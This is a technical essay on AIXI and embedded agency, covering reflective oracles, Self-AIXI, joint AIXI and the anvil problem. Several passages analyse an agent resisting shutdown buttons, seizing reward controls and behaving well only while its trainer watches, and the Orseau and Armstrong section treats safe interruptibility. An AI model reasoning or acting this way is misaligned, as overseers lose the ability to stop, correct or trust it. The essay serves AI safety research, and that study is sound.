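Stuart Armstrong, of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, asked what an AIXI-like machine would protect if it had some practice. In his example, the machine tries to maximize the number of "grues" in the world. At each step it outputs either 1, which creates a grue, or 0, which destroys one. It can see the number of grues and the time.

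The first kind of interference is a power button that switches the machine off for one step. The machine doesn't experience a gap. It sees the clock jump from 7 to 9, and if thieves took three grues while it was off, it also sees the number of grues fall. After a few presses, its best hypothesis is that the button makes the world jump forward and makes grues disappear, so it tries to stop people from pressing it. It might also learn to avoid power surges and knocks that have the same effect, and so protect its power supply without knowing that it needs power to think.

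The loss of grues is essential here because AIXI adds up the rewards of the steps it experiences, and a skipped hour does not in itself reduce that total. If the grues were in a locked shed, AIXI would have no reason to care about the button. AIXI also learns little about permanent interruptions from short ones. A program in which the world always jumps forward by one step fits the machine's experience as well as a program in which a bigger blow ends everything.

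In the second case, the button reverses the machine's decisions, so that it outputs 0 when it would have output 1. The number of grues then falls, but the machine has no reason to prevent the press. In its history, every 1 created a grue and every 0 destroyed one, both before and after the press. Its programs only have to predict percepts from actions, and they can do this perfectly without including the button. One critic objected that the machine would notice that grues decline whenever somebody presses the button. But its own outputs already explain the decline, and none of its hypotheses are about why it chose those outputs.

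The third case is the erasure of the machine's memory. AIXI can't learn from experience that this is bad, because it forgets the experience. It can't work this out in advance either, because in its equation every future choice is made with the whole history available.

The last case, in which somebody alters the memory instead of erasing it, is less clear. Suppose the machine remembers the numbers of grues as 1, 2, 3, 3, 5, 6. It knows of no way to create two grues at once, and the rest of its records suggest there were four grues the second time it remembers three. Armstrong argues that the machine would conclude something odd happened in the world at that moment, look for the cause, and try to prevent or repeat it depending on whether the change was good.

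A critic replied that the machine could not trace the change to its cause. If somebody alters the memory of step 10 at step 100, the cause comes 90 steps after the apparent effect. AIXI's programs produce percepts in order, so the percept at step 10 cannot depend on anything that AIXI's later actions influence. Armstrong answered that the machine might learn to recognise when people were planning to press the button, and treat the plan as the cause. This works only if the plan already exists at step 10 and the forgery leaves inconsistencies in the memory, because a consistent forgery would leave the machine with no evidence that the world had ever been different.

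Another objection is that AIXI values only its reward signal, not grues. If a person sent it a signal for each grue, it would have reason to seize the controls, as with the reward button. Armstrong's conclusions still hold if "grues" stands for whatever keeps the signal high, but the machine would then guard different things. For example, a machine that had fixed its reward wire at the maximum would have no reason to avoid an hour without power if it expected the wire to be the same afterwards.

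### Training it to act as if it had a body

These cases suggest that experience can sometimes take the place of self-knowledge. In *Can AIXI be trained to do anything a human can?*, Armstrong (2014) proposes that a person provide this experience by lowering AIXI's reward whenever something dangerous comes near the computer. If the dangers are varied enough, AIXI should learn plans that closely resemble self-defence. The person could also reward AIXI for looking after a robot that repairs it. AIXI would then behave as though it valued being repaired, even though it would still have no model of itself.

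Armstrong does not promise that this would work, and admits that it might require an unfeasibly intelligent trainer. He claims that unqualified statements about how AIXI would or wouldn't behave are mistaken.

One reader objected that AIXI might learn a slightly different rule, namely that a person sensing danger is bad. That rule predicts the rewards better than the intended one, because people sometimes fail to notice dangers. AIXI could then satisfy it by removing the person's fear. Another reader pointed out that training of this kind just changes AIXI's prior. If $s_0$ is the record of the training, AIXI afterwards treats any later sequence $s$ according to

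$$P'(s) = P(s_0 s \mid s_0)$$

where $s_0 s$ is the first record followed by the second. A designer who wants a particular $P'$ might do better to choose it directly than to look for a training record that happens to produce it.

Rob Bensinger's *The Problem with AIXI* (2014) examines training more thoroughly, as a dialogue between Rob, who argues Yudkowsky's side, and Xia, a fictional defender of AIXI. Xia first suggests pointing a scanner at the computer's transistors so that AIXI can learn how its hardware works. Rob replies that AIXI would learn to predict the scanner's readings but would still assume that its future actions come from using its memories correctly.

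Xia then proposes small punishments as a warning. The trainer lowers the reward a little when AIXI begins to lift the anvil, and lowers it further as the anvil rises. AIXI doesn't have to understand death to learn from this, and it generalises extremely well. After eight deadly things have each brought more punishment as they came closer, it should predict that a ninth will do the same.

However, some dangers give no warning. A trainer can punish a robot whose job is to cure cancer for going near a cliff, but a robot that rescues climbers has to work at the edge, where one wrong movement is fatal. Other dangers erase what AIXI would have learned from them, as when it tampers with its memory and forgets that it did so.

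The punishments also have to be large. Suppose AIXI gets a reward of 0.5 per step, has 1,000 steps left, and sees a 1 per cent chance that jumping off the cliff would raise its reward to 1 per step. Otherwise, it expects the jump to change nothing. The jump then adds 5 units of reward on average, so a punishment of less than 5 units won't prevent it. To deter AIXI whatever it suspects the jump will bring, the threatened punishment has to be about as large as all the reward it could still collect.

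Rob's best objection is that AIXI learns to tell when the trainer is paying attention. It sees a hand move towards the punishment button before each punishment, and suspects that there will be no punishment when the hand is absent. It can test this the first time it is alone near the cliff, and it will be right. The training has taught it when the trainer will punish it, but nothing about cliffs. The reward button has the same problem.

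Xia also suggests putting AIXI in a simulated hell for a while before it starts work, so that it expects to return there if it loses its body. This amounts to installing a dogmatic prior by training. The belief protects the computer only as long as AIXI never tests it, and it could also stop AIXI from trying harmless actions.

The dialogue is less convincing on whether AIXI can learn from what happens to others. Rob says that people see others die and infer that they could die too, but that AIXI can't make this inference because it doesn't regard itself as one of a group of similar agents. A reader of the dialogue proposed a test in which several AIXItl robots share a room with mirrors, each reads the others' percepts through a cable, and an anvil is dropped on one of them. The rest then receive garbage from that robot's cable.

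Another reader answered that the survivors have not experienced anything like death, because their own percepts continue. That is true, but AIXI predicts with programs, and a short program for this room would simulate all the robots by the same rules and print what one of them perceives. That program would predict that an anvil would turn this robot's percepts, including its reward, to garbage too. That prediction would give the robot enough reason to avoid anvils, even though it would not teach the robot that damage could change its choices.

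### Human dualists and pain

Hutter has a simpler reason for thinking that AIXI would not drop the anvil. For much of history, people believed that they had souls separate from their bodies, and they mostly functioned well, so a false belief about the boundary between mind and world need not lead to reckless behaviour.

The usual reply is that these dualists could feel pain. People born without that ability do things similar to dropping an anvil on their heads. Some have jumped off roofs to impress their friends, poked themselves in the eye until they went blind, or walked on an injured foot until it turned septic. Dualists may therefore have survived more because they felt pain than because they reasoned well.

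Engineers could also give a robot pain, using sensors on its body that lower its reward when something damages it or is about to. AIXI would learn to avoid whatever set the sensors off, so nobody would have to tell it which object was its body. Wyeth thinks that pain sensors, repairs and some supervision would improve its chances of surviving early on, before it has learned what is dangerous.

Pain works as long as AIXI can't get around it. A robot that understood its own wiring would see that cutting the wire from the sensors also ends the pain. People take painkillers for the same reason, usually knowing that the injury is still there. AIXI would know this too, and would have reason to protect an injured arm if it needed the arm to earn reward, but it would have no such reason to protect an injured computer. Wyeth accepts that AIXI would probably destroy itself because of this flaw once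 it was powerful enough to plan around its pain signals.

### Recomputing its own past

Wyeth and Hutter disagreed about the anvil for some time before they found that they were using slightly different definitions of AIXI. The usual definition specifies what AIXI does after any history that it could have produced itself. It does not cover off-policy histories, which contain actions that AIXI would not have chosen. If electrodes in the computer force an action, the history becomes off-policy, so the definition has to specify what AIXI does after that.

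The obvious way to extend AIXI is to take the recorded actions as given and choose the best next action. Wyeth compares this with watching a friend play a video game badly and taking over the controller. The friend's mistakes reveal nothing about the rules of the game. Similarly, this version of AIXI sees that it took some odd actions but learns nothing about electrodes from them.

Wyeth's alternative ignores the recorded actions and remembers only its percepts. It uses them to work out what it would have done at each step in turn, from the first up to the present. It then chooses its next action based on these recomputed actions and the real percepts.

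The difference appears when the robot can see its own arm. Suppose AIXI would choose "left" at each of ten steps, but during steps 4 to 6 an engineer holds a magnet against the computer and the arm moves right.

| Steps | Magnet | Action in the record | Recomputed action | What the camera shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | away | left | left | arm goes left |
| 4 to 6 | on the computer | right | left | arm goes right |
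| 7 to 10 | away | left | left | arm goes left |

The first version compares the record with the camera and finds that the arm always did what AIXI chose. The second compares the recomputed actions with the camera and finds three failures, all with the magnet in place. It rules out the hypothesis that the arm always carries out the computed action, but keeps the hypothesis that it does so except when there is a magnet on the computer. The same method would solve Armstrong's case of the reversed decisions. The recomputed outputs would all be 1, the grues would be disappearing anyway, and the button would be the obvious explanation. AIXI could act on this once somebody had undone the reversal.

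Wyeth proves that two descriptions of this kind of interference give every sequence of percepts the same probability. In the first, something replaces the agent's intended actions with others, with probabilities that may depend on the history, and the replacements go into an ordinary environment. In the second, the agent's actions are exactly as intended, but the environment contains an extra stage that replaces them on arrival. If a magnet turns "left" into "right" one time in ten, for example, each sequence of percepts has the same probability whether the fault is in the robot's head or in its arm.

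The result matters because the second description is among AIXI's hypotheses, provided that a program can compute the interference. AIXI only has to learn that events at a certain place in the world spoil its actions, without believing that its choices depend on a computer. It can learn this like any other regularity.

The theorem does not cover anvils. To extend the argument from magnets to anvils, Wyeth assumes that engineers first interfere with AIXI's computer in harmless ways and let AIXI learn about the outside world. Because AIXI prefers simple explanations, it should then infer that if a small disturbance to the computer spoils a few actions, crushing it would spoil all of them permanently. This inference seems reasonable for an agent that generalises well, but it is informal, and AIXI might not make it if it had never seen any interference.

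Wyeth also assumes that the machine does the recomputing correctly. The engineers are disturbing the same computer that runs the programs for checking the past, so if a magnet also corrupted the check, its effects could go undetected. Stored percepts could be corrupted too, and a consistent forgery of them would mislead this version of AIXI as badly as it would mislead the original.

Recomputing also takes longer as the agent gets older. After 1,000 steps, it multiplies the work by about 1,000, though Wyeth notes that the nearly optimal version of AIXI stays limit computable. An approximation that gets more computing power might also conclude that interference caused its earlier, cruder choices and that more computing power prevents interference. It would then have a reason to seek more, but Wyeth could not prove whether this would happen. *Announcing AIXI Labs*, the notice of a new AIXI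 safety laboratory, still lists among its unanswered questions how embedded agents reason about themselves as they improve.

### Whether AIXI would think its actions have no effect

An agent that learns a great deal about its own computer might have the opposite problem. In *AIXI and Existential Despair* (2011), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argues that an approximation to AIXI would come to doubt that its actions had any effect, and would then behave erratically. In his example, the computer sits in an indestructible box, so an anvil couldn't damage it. One wire brings percepts in, and another carries actions out.

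Christiano compares two models of the world that both predict every percept correctly. In Model 1, the agent's action determines the signal on the outgoing wire, and the laws of physics determine everything else. Model 2 simulates the whole physical world, including the computer, and derives the signal on the outgoing wire from that simulation instead of from the agent's action.

Model 1 needs extra code to specify where in the physical world the action takes effect. Christiano puts this at about 10,000 bits, so Model 2 gets $2^{10000}$ times as much weight as Model 1. Under Model 2, the agent's actions make no difference, so Model 2 gives the agent no reason to prefer one action to another.

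Model 1 could still determine what the agent does if it were the only other model, but many models have weights in between. Christiano gives the example of a model in which the agent's actions have no effect, except that outputting one particular 19-bit string brings a large reward. If that rule takes 100 bits to write, this model has $2^{9900}$ times the weight of Model 1. The agent would try the string, fail to get the reward, and move on to the next model of this kind. Christiano expects the agent's behaviour to be almost entirely arbitrary.

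The first of Wyeth's two replies is that AIXI's programs receive its actions as input, so they need no bits to specify where the actions come from. This is correct, but Model 1 still needs the 10,000 bits to specify where the actions go.

A related objection to Christiano's argument is stronger. Model 2 has to predict the agent's actions, and no program could do that for ever if the agent were AIXI. Suppose that Model 2 has only an even chance of guessing some of the actions correctly, and that the percepts show whether it did. Each of these actions then halves Model 2's weight relative to Model 1's. After 10,000 of them, Model 2 has lost its advantage, which takes less than three hours at one action per second.

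This answer is weaker for a computable approximation, because a large enough program could predict the approximation's actions exactly. The approximation couldn't run that program, since it can't simulate itself. Christiano discusses this as a possible escape for the agent, but thinks a sensible method of inference would still give weight to a model that is probably right but too slow to check. The agent might also watch its own hardware and see the signal forming before it reaches the wire. So Christiano's worry seems wrong for AIXI but unresolved for machines that approximate it.

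Wyeth's second reply is that the strange models would cancel out, because for every model in which some string brings extra reward, another model of about the same length has that string bring a loss. Christiano considers such a cancellation extremely unlikely, and the relative weights of the models support that view. If Model 1 has only $2^{-9900}$ of the weight of a typical strange model, the strange models have to cancel almost perfectly for Model 1 to determine AIXI's choice. Nothing about a universal machine guarantees that. The limits on reward also make gains and losses asymmetric, because an agent that already gets 0.9 out of 1 can lose far more than it can gain.

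### Exposed code

Christiano's box had only two wires, but a real computer also affects the world in other ways. It gives off heat, and other agents may be able to read its program. Nate Soares's *Failures of an Embodied AIXI* (2014) describes two games in which AIXItl loses reward because of such effects, even though nobody damages it.

The first game lasts five steps on a grid with two squares. A robot called Rob has cargo worth \$1, and another called Omega has cargo worth \$100. Omega will drop its cargo for Rob to take only if the first eight registers of Rob's memory contain a simple program that plainly commits Rob to dropping its own cargo in return. Omega does not simulate Rob, because Rob's program may be enormous.

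A short program written for this game wins it easily, but AIXItl never wins, however often it plays. AIXItl can choose only what goes into Rob's output register. It has no action that changes the other registers, which hold AIXItl itself.

In the second game, Rob and Omega each get 2 if they cooperate. Rob can get 3 by exploiting Omega, which leaves Omega with 0, but working out how takes a lot of computation. Omega can ensure that both get 1 by defecting, and it does so whenever its thermometer shows Rob heating up. The sensible policy for Rob is to cooperate without computing much. AIXItl runs its whole list of programs in every cycle, whatever it decides, so it always heats up and gets 1. Over 1,000 rounds it would collect 1,000 instead of 2,000.

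Soares presents these games as counterexamples to Hutter's claim that AIXItl is superior to every other agent with the same limits on time and length. Wyeth replies that AIXItl only has to match programs that provably never overestimate their own expected reward. That narrows the claim but doesn't answer these counterexamples. Hutter's comparison assumes that agents affect the world only through their actions, which isn't true in Soares's games.

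Wyeth also objects that nobody could expose AIXI's code, because AIXI is uncomputable and has no code. For the same reason, the games apply to AIXItl as built into a particular robot, not to AIXI. Another objection is that people would do no better in such games. If a doctor agreed to treat a patient only when a brain scan showed some exact pattern, most patients could do little except try to think about one thing rather than another.

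That comparison suggests a remedy in which an inner agent chooses what an outer program computes. In the first game, AIXItl could output a complete program for Rob, which would run for a while and then reload AIXItl from a backup. This would let AIXItl show Omega the registers that Omega wants to see. Soares had anticipated something similar and doubted that such an agent would still count as AIXItl. If an agent can replace its own program, nothing guarantees that the new program will learn or plan, so the theorems about AIXItl no longer apply.

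Wyeth considers such situations very rare in practice. The first game is contrived. The second is less so, because real computers reveal information through their heat and power use, and attackers exploit this. But an engineer could deal with a thermometer by adding insulation, without changing the theory of intelligence.

### Letting people interrupt it

AIXI's blindness to interference could also be useful, since people may want to stop an agent that is doing harm. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), describe a robot that can sort boxes in a warehouse or earn more reward by fetching boxes from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside. The robot loses reward each time, so it learns to stay indoors even though its designers wanted it to fetch boxes. A cleverer robot might learn to disable its shutdown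 button.

Their solution is to make an interruption look like the agent's own decision. When the operator presses the button, the agent temporarily follows a different policy, such as standing still, and its percepts contain no sign of an outside force. An agent is *safely interruptible* if it still learns to act as well as it would if nobody ever interrupted it again. It then has no reason to avoid the button or to seek it out.

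Orseau and Armstrong call AIXI a poor candidate for safe interruptibility because it can stop exploring too early. Their proof instead covers a version of Lattimore and Hutter's weakly asymptotically optimal agent, which they show is safely interruptible, by the same weak standard, in every deterministic computable environment.

The proof requires that the agent sometimes ignores the button, because otherwise the interruptions could keep it from exploring. At step $t$, a press works with probability

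$$1-\frac{1}{\log(t+1)}$$

With natural logarithms, this is about 93 per cent after a million steps and reaches 99 per cent only after about $10^{43}$ steps. An emergency stop that fails one time in fourteen is too unreliable to use, but the theorem does show that an ideal learner need not resist being stopped.

This method conflicts with Wyeth's remedy for the anvil problem, because Orseau and Armstrong need an agent that mistakes forced actions for its own choices. Wyeth's recomputing agent would notice that it had intended to fetch a box but had stood still, and that this happened whenever somebody pressed the button. If the interruptions reduced its reward, it would have the same reason to keep people away from the button as to keep anvils away from its computer.

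## Versions of AIXI that can represent themselves

An agent can have an exact hypothesis about itself only if its own behaviour is among the hypotheses it can consider. AIXI's is not, because its behaviour is harder to compute than any environment it considers. *Embedded Agency* points out that an agent of this kind has to be larger than its environment.

Adding more powerful hypotheses to the list does not help by itself. If the candidate environments could consult a halting oracle, an agent that weighed all of them would need an even stronger oracle, and its behaviour would again be missing from the list. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, notes that the same problem arises in prediction for every deterministic oracle, one that always gives the same answer to the same question. The most successful solution uses an oracle that sometimes answers at random.

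### Two copies of AIXI in one game

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. Player A gets a reward of 1 if the coins match, and player B gets it if they differ. If both players are AIXI, each one's environment contains the other, and neither has a hypothesis that describes its environment exactly. AIXI might still predict its opponent fairly well with an approximate program, but the theorems that guarantee accurate predictions don't apply.

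Showing each player the other's program doesn't help, because if A predicts B by running B's program, and B predicts A the same way, neither simulation ever finishes.

In 1993 the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed that players who repeat a known game forever end up close to a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can gain by changing strategy alone, if two conditions hold. Each player must act optimally given their beliefs, and those beliefs must give some positive probability to what the other player actually does, which Kalai and Lehrer called a *grain of truth*. It is difficult to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best replies to beliefs about that class.

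Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, give a small class of strategies that works for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In one version of this game, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. The class contains every strategy of the form "cooperate until step $t$ or until the other player defects, then defect forever". Whatever a player believes about which of these strategies it faces, its best reply is also in the class. But if the class also includes "tit for tat", which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, the best reply may fall outside the class.

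### An oracle that may toss a coin

In 2015 Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano proposed the *reflective oracle*. It answers questions of the form "does this program, on this input, print a 1 with probability above $p$?" The programs can toss coins and can consult the same oracle, so some questions concern programs that depend on the answers. The oracle obeys three rules:

1. If the program prints a 1 with probability above $p$, the answer is yes.
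2. If the program prints a 0 with probability above $1-p$, the answer is no.
3. In every other case the answer may be yes, no or random.

The last rule avoids the paradox that Turing used to rule out a program that decides whether other programs halt. A program could ask the oracle whether the program itself will print a 1 with probability above 1/2, then print 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. The oracle would be wrong if it always answered yes, because the program would always print 0, and wrong if it always answered no, because the program would always print 1. Answering yes 70 per cent of the time fails too, because the program would then print a 1 only 30 per cent of the time, and the oracle should always answer no.

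The oracle is consistent only if it answers yes exactly half the time. The contrary program then prints a 1 with probability exactly 1/2, so neither of the first two rules applies and the oracle may answer at random. If the program asks about 1/3 instead of 1/2, the oracle has to answer yes two thirds of the time.

Suppose a program prints 1 with probability 0.5, prints 0 with probability 0.3 and otherwise runs for ever without printing anything. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) require the oracle to assign 1 a particular probability between 0.5 and 0.7. The oracle thus divides the missing 0.2 between the two outcomes, which turns the semimeasure into an ordinary probability measure.

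A program can find this number by asking about 1/2, then about 1/4 or 3/4, and so on. Ten questions narrow it down to an interval 1/1024 wide. The program never has to run the one it asks about, so two players can predict each other without an endless chain of simulations.

### Reflective AIXI

The original proof showed that a reflective oracle exists but gave no way to find one. Leike and colleagues describe a search that converges on one by filling in a table of answers. At stage $k$, the table covers the first $k$ questions, with the probability of a yes rounded to a multiple of $2^{-k}$. The search runs the programs in those questions for $k$ steps and rejects the table if it already breaks one of the first two rules. If no acceptable table extends the current one, the search goes back a stage. Each stage has only finitely many possible tables, so the search can return to it only finitely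 often. Every answer therefore settles eventually, which makes the oracle limit computable.

A reflective oracle therefore can't serve as a halting oracle. If it could, a program could use it to calculate how the limit-computable oracle would answer a question about that program and then reliably do the opposite, so even randomizing the answer couldn't make it consistent.

Reflective AIXI considers all environments that a program with access to the oracle can compute. The weighted mixture of these environments belongs to the same class, and so does an optimal way of acting in it. To choose between left, with a value of 0.8, and right, with a value of 0.6, the agent writes a program that prints a 1 with probability

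$$\frac{0.8-0.6+1}{2}=0.6$$

and asks the oracle whether this is above 1/2. The answer is yes, so it goes left. If the values were equal, the probability would be exactly 1/2 and the oracle might answer at random, which does no harm because either action would be optimal. Ties were one of the things that made ordinary AIXI so hard to compute. Wyeth and Hutter consider reflective AIXI an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach, partly because a program can approximate it in the limit without settling for nearly optimal actions.

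Each of two reflective AIXIs can have the other on its list. Wyeth and colleagues prove that if the two agents know the game and play it repeatedly for ever, they come close to a Nash equilibrium. The 2016 paper had not fully established this. In matching pennies, players who care almost only about the next reward end up choosing heads about half the time, although Bayesian reasoning does not require a player to randomise.

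If the players don't know the game, a grain of truth is not enough. Leike and colleagues give an example in which A keeps repeating heads, heads, tails while B always shows heads, so A wins two thirds of the rounds. B could win every round by showing the opposite of A's pattern, but a dogmatic prior makes B expect a reward of 0 forever if it shows tails, so it never tries tails. Players that use Thompson sampling explore enough to avoid this mistake. With high probability, they end up playing nearly best replies to each other in any computable game, even if they start out not knowing that there are other players.

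### The choice among oracles

More than one oracle can satisfy the three rules. For example, suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program itself will print 1 with probability above 1/2, then prints 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. The oracle can always answer yes, always answer no, or answer at random with equal probability, and each is consistent with the rules.

This freedom matters when two agents have to coordinate. Suppose two robots meet head-on in a corridor and can pass only if both keep left or both keep right. If each keeps left because it predicts that the other will, both predictions are correct, and the same is true of keeping right. A shared oracle can settle on either side, so it can serve as a traffic convention that the robots never had to agree on. Robots with different oracles might collide. They could learn a habit as simple as "always keep right",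 but a program with one oracle may not be able to compute everything that a program with another oracle does.

Wyeth and colleagues call the shared oracle a critical assumption and find it hard to justify for separate players. They suggest that it might suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind. The assumption is more reasonable for one agent that has to model itself and its surroundings, because the agent can use the same oracle for both. The surroundings don't have to contain an oracle.

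The choice of oracle also affects a dispute about matching pennies. In 2001 Dean Foster and Peyton Young argued that after a tiny random shift to each payoff, the two actions will almost never have exactly equal values. They concluded that rational players will then stop randomising and cannot all keep predicting each other correctly, because whoever predicts the other's next move will exploit it. Wyeth and colleagues reply that arbitrary real-valued shifts fall outside their class of games, and that the oracle can make the two values exactly equal by how it divides the missing probability of programs that never halt. Their reply is a valid answer to the impossibility proof, but it makes the equilibrium depend on fine details of the oracle that have no obvious counterpart in real players.

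### Self-AIXI

Reflective AIXI still plans by searching through all possible futures. Self-AIXI, which Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, introduced in 2023, predicts its own future actions instead. It has the usual mixture $\xi$ over environments and a second mixture $\zeta$ over policies, and it updates $\zeta$ on its own actions just as it updates $\xi$ on its percepts. After a history $h$, it takes the action

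$$\arg\max_a Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a)$$

where $Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a)$ is the discounted reward it expects if it takes action $a$ now and then behaves as $\zeta$ predicts. It optimises only the current step and leaves the rest to prediction.

Suppose the box with two buttons and a lamp becomes a game of two presses, and the lamp is off at the start of every game. Self-AIXI is sure that it will press right on the second turn if the lamp is still off, and it gives probability $q$ to pressing left if the lamp is on. Starting with the right button is worth $1+1=2$. Starting with the left button is worth

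$$0+5q+(1-q)=1+4q$$

so the agent starts with the left button if $q$ is above 1/4. If $q$ is 0.5, it presses left and lights the lamp. On the second turn, pressing left gives 5 and pressing right gives 1, so it presses left again. It has now seen itself do so, which raises $q$, and in the next game starting left looks even better. In this way, the agent gradually learns a plan that AIXI would find by search.

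But if $q$ is initially 0.1, the agent estimates that starting left is worth only 1.4. It therefore starts right in every game, never sees a lit lamp, and never learns that it would have made the best move.

Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's expected reward converges to AIXI's under two assumptions, one of which is that the class of policies in $\zeta$ includes Self-AIXI's own policy (a "grain of truth" about itself). They left finding such a class to future work, and Wyeth and colleagues later supplied one using a reflective oracle.

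The other assumption is that the agent is "sensible off-policy", which means roughly that its predicted behaviour is not much further from optimal after the actions it avoids than after those it takes. In the example with $q$ at 0.1, predicted behaviour is optimal after a right press but falls 3.6 short after a left press, which is the sort of gap the assumption excludes. Catt and colleagues conjecture that the assumption holds outside exotic cases. Wyeth and colleagues call it slightly unnatural and point out that nobody has shown that it holds for any combination of policies and environments.

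In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee remove this assumption by having Self-AIXI occasionally act at random. An agent that sometimes starts left by accident will see the lit lamp, press left and correct its beliefs about itself. They prove that this version becomes nearly optimal, but its continuing random moves keep it from being fully optimal. Its own policy must still be in the class.

Catt and colleagues also tested a computable approximation of Self-AIXI against a similar approximation of AIXI that planned by search. The Self-AIXI approximation did better in three environments and equally well in the other two.

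### Joint AIXI

Self-AIXI treats its beliefs about itself as independent of its beliefs about the world. Wyeth and Hutter examine a more direct approach, in which an agent they call *joint AIXI* applies Solomonoff's predictor to the whole sequence of actions and percepts. Researchers had usually assumed that this agent would fail, but had not proved it.

Joint AIXI's own actions are evidence about which hypothesis is true. Suppose two hypotheses have equal weight. Under the cheerful one, the agent goes left with probability 0.9 and always gets a reward of 1. Under the gloomy one, it goes left with probability 0.1 and always gets 0. AIXI doesn't update on its own choices, so it expects 0.5 from either action. Joint AIXI expects

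$$\frac{0.5\times0.9}{0.5\times0.9+0.5\times0.1}=0.9$$

from going left and 0.1 from going right, so it goes left, even though neither hypothesis makes the reward depend on the action. An agent that chooses the action it would be gladdest to learn it had taken is following *evidential decision theory*. *Causal decision theory* counts only what an action brings about.

Wyeth and Hutter then consider perhaps the simplest possible environment, in which the agent outputs a 0 or a 1 and receives the same number as its reward. This copying rule is on AIXI's list, so the probability AIXI gives to an unbroken run of copies can never fall below the rule's initial weight. For joint AIXI, this probability falls to zero on some sequences of actions, even though every percept copies the action before it.

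The difference arises because joint AIXI's hypotheses must also predict the actions. Every hypothesis that includes the copying rule also includes a guess about the actions, and it loses weight when that guess is wrong. The proof adapts a 2011 result by Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane, who used the predictor's own forecasts to choose the unconstrained bits to make the predictor keep failing.

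Rescaling the forecasts to add up to one at each step fixes this failure. Wyeth and Hutter show that the rescaled predictor learns every deterministic environment in its class, whoever chooses the actions. They doubt that the result extends to environments that involve chance, but the question is open.

The negative result relies on an adversary to choose the actions. A working agent chooses its own actions and might never produce such a sequence. In the copying environment, the best policy is to output 1 every time, which is a computable sequence that Solomonoff's predictor handles well. Wyeth and Hutter considered worst-case actions because joint AIXI's policy lies outside its hypothesis class, which leaves few useful guarantees about what it will do. Whether joint AIXI learns to behave well in ordinary environments remains unknown.

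A reflective oracle removes the problem with copied actions. Kusum proves that the reflective version of Solomonoff's predictor learns any computable rule that covers only part of a sequence, even if the rule is probabilistic and an adversary chooses the rest of the sequence. The proof compares the predictor with a second one that follows the rule where it applies and uses the first predictor's forecasts everywhere else. The oracle makes those forecasts computable, so the second predictor is one of the first predictor's hypotheses, and the first cannot do much worse than any of its hypotheses. If the description of the rule and a fixed overhead together take 100 bits, the expected total of the squared errors on the rule is at most about 35 over the whole infinite sequence.

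### Agents that resemble one another

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, by Alexander Meulemans and colleagues, combines joint prediction with reflective oracles. Its agents form beliefs about *universes*, which are complete descriptions of how the agent and everything around it behave, including other agents and how they learn. As in joint AIXI, an agent's own choice can be evidence about the rest of the universe. The oracle ensures that the class of universes the agent considers includes the one it is in.

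This changes how an agent plays against its own copy. In one round of the prisoner's dilemma with the rewards given earlier, if the other player makes the same choice with probability $s$, cooperating has an expected reward of $2s$ and defecting has an expected reward of $s+3(1-s)=3-2s$. The agent cooperates if $s$ is above 3/4. An exact copy in the same position is certain to make the same choice, so cooperating brings 2 and defecting brings 1.

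A causal decision theorist would object that the copy's choice doesn't depend on this agent's choice, so defecting always brings one unit more. The usual reply is that two copies that reason this way both get one unit instead of two. This reply is strong for exact copies, but the same reasoning is risky, as shown by the case of the cheerful and gloomy hypotheses, where the agent chose an action purely because it was good news.

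Meulemans and colleagues also prove that a universal prior always makes an agent's policy informative about its environment. Suppose the agent's program is 1,000 bits long. Describing a universe that also contains an unrelated program of the same length takes about 2,000 bits, while describing one with two copies of the agent's program takes 1,000 bits plus perhaps 20 more to run it twice. The universe with two copies therefore starts with about $2^{980}$ times as much weight. The preference for simple hypotheses favours universes in which other agents resemble this one, at least until their behaviour shows otherwise.

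The main convergence theorem shows that these agents approach a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each agent's policy is a nearly best response to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar the others are. Those beliefs can be wrong about actions that no agent takes, so two similar agents that each believe the other chooses independently could keep defecting forever. The theorem allows cooperation but does not guarantee it. It also requires a grain of truth, which the construction obtains from a reflective oracle that all the agents share. Wyeth and colleagues' doubt about separate players therefore applies here too.

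### A copy, an injury and an upgrade

In 2012, Orseau and Ring made a more extreme proposal, called space-time embedded intelligence, which comes in several degrees. In the last, the agent is just a set of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the universe. Wyeth and Hutter think this captures every problem of embeddedness but assumes too little to be a useful theory of intelligence.

The table compares how these agents would handle an exact copy of themselves, damage to their own decision-making and an increase in their computing power. Unlike the entries on copies, those on damage and computing power are based mostly on the agents' definitions, because few theorems address these cases directly.

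| Agent | Exact copy | Damage to its choices | More computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | no | no | no |
| Reflective AIXI | yes, with a shared oracle | only as interference with its actions | no |
| Self-AIXI | yes, with a shared oracle | yes, as worse predicted actions | no, but an approximation might |
| Joint AIXI | no | can predict it, but plans as if it will choose well | no |
| Embedded universal predictive intelligence | yes, with a shared oracle | yes, if it predicts its later actions instead of optimising them | no |
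| Space-time embedded agent | as identical bits | as altered bits | as additional bits |

The last row describes what the framework can express, but the framework does not guarantee that the bits that make up the agent form hypotheses about anything.

An agent that can represent a copy of itself can't necessarily represent an injury to itself. Reflective AIXI can predict that an anvil would stop another reflective AIXI from acting, but it still plans as if it will always choose well itself, which is the assumption behind the anvil problem.

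Self-AIXI drops AIXI's assumption that it will go on choosing the best actions whatever happens to it. Suppose a robot earns 1 per step by pressing the correct one of two buttons. Walking past a strong magnet would earn it a bonus of 2 but make it press at random for the next ten steps. AIXI expects to press the correct button every time either way, so it values the walk at $2+10=12$ and staying away at 10, and it walks past the magnet. A Self-AIXI that has seen itself press at random after earlier exposures expects to be correct half the time, so it values the walk at $2+5=7$ and stays away.

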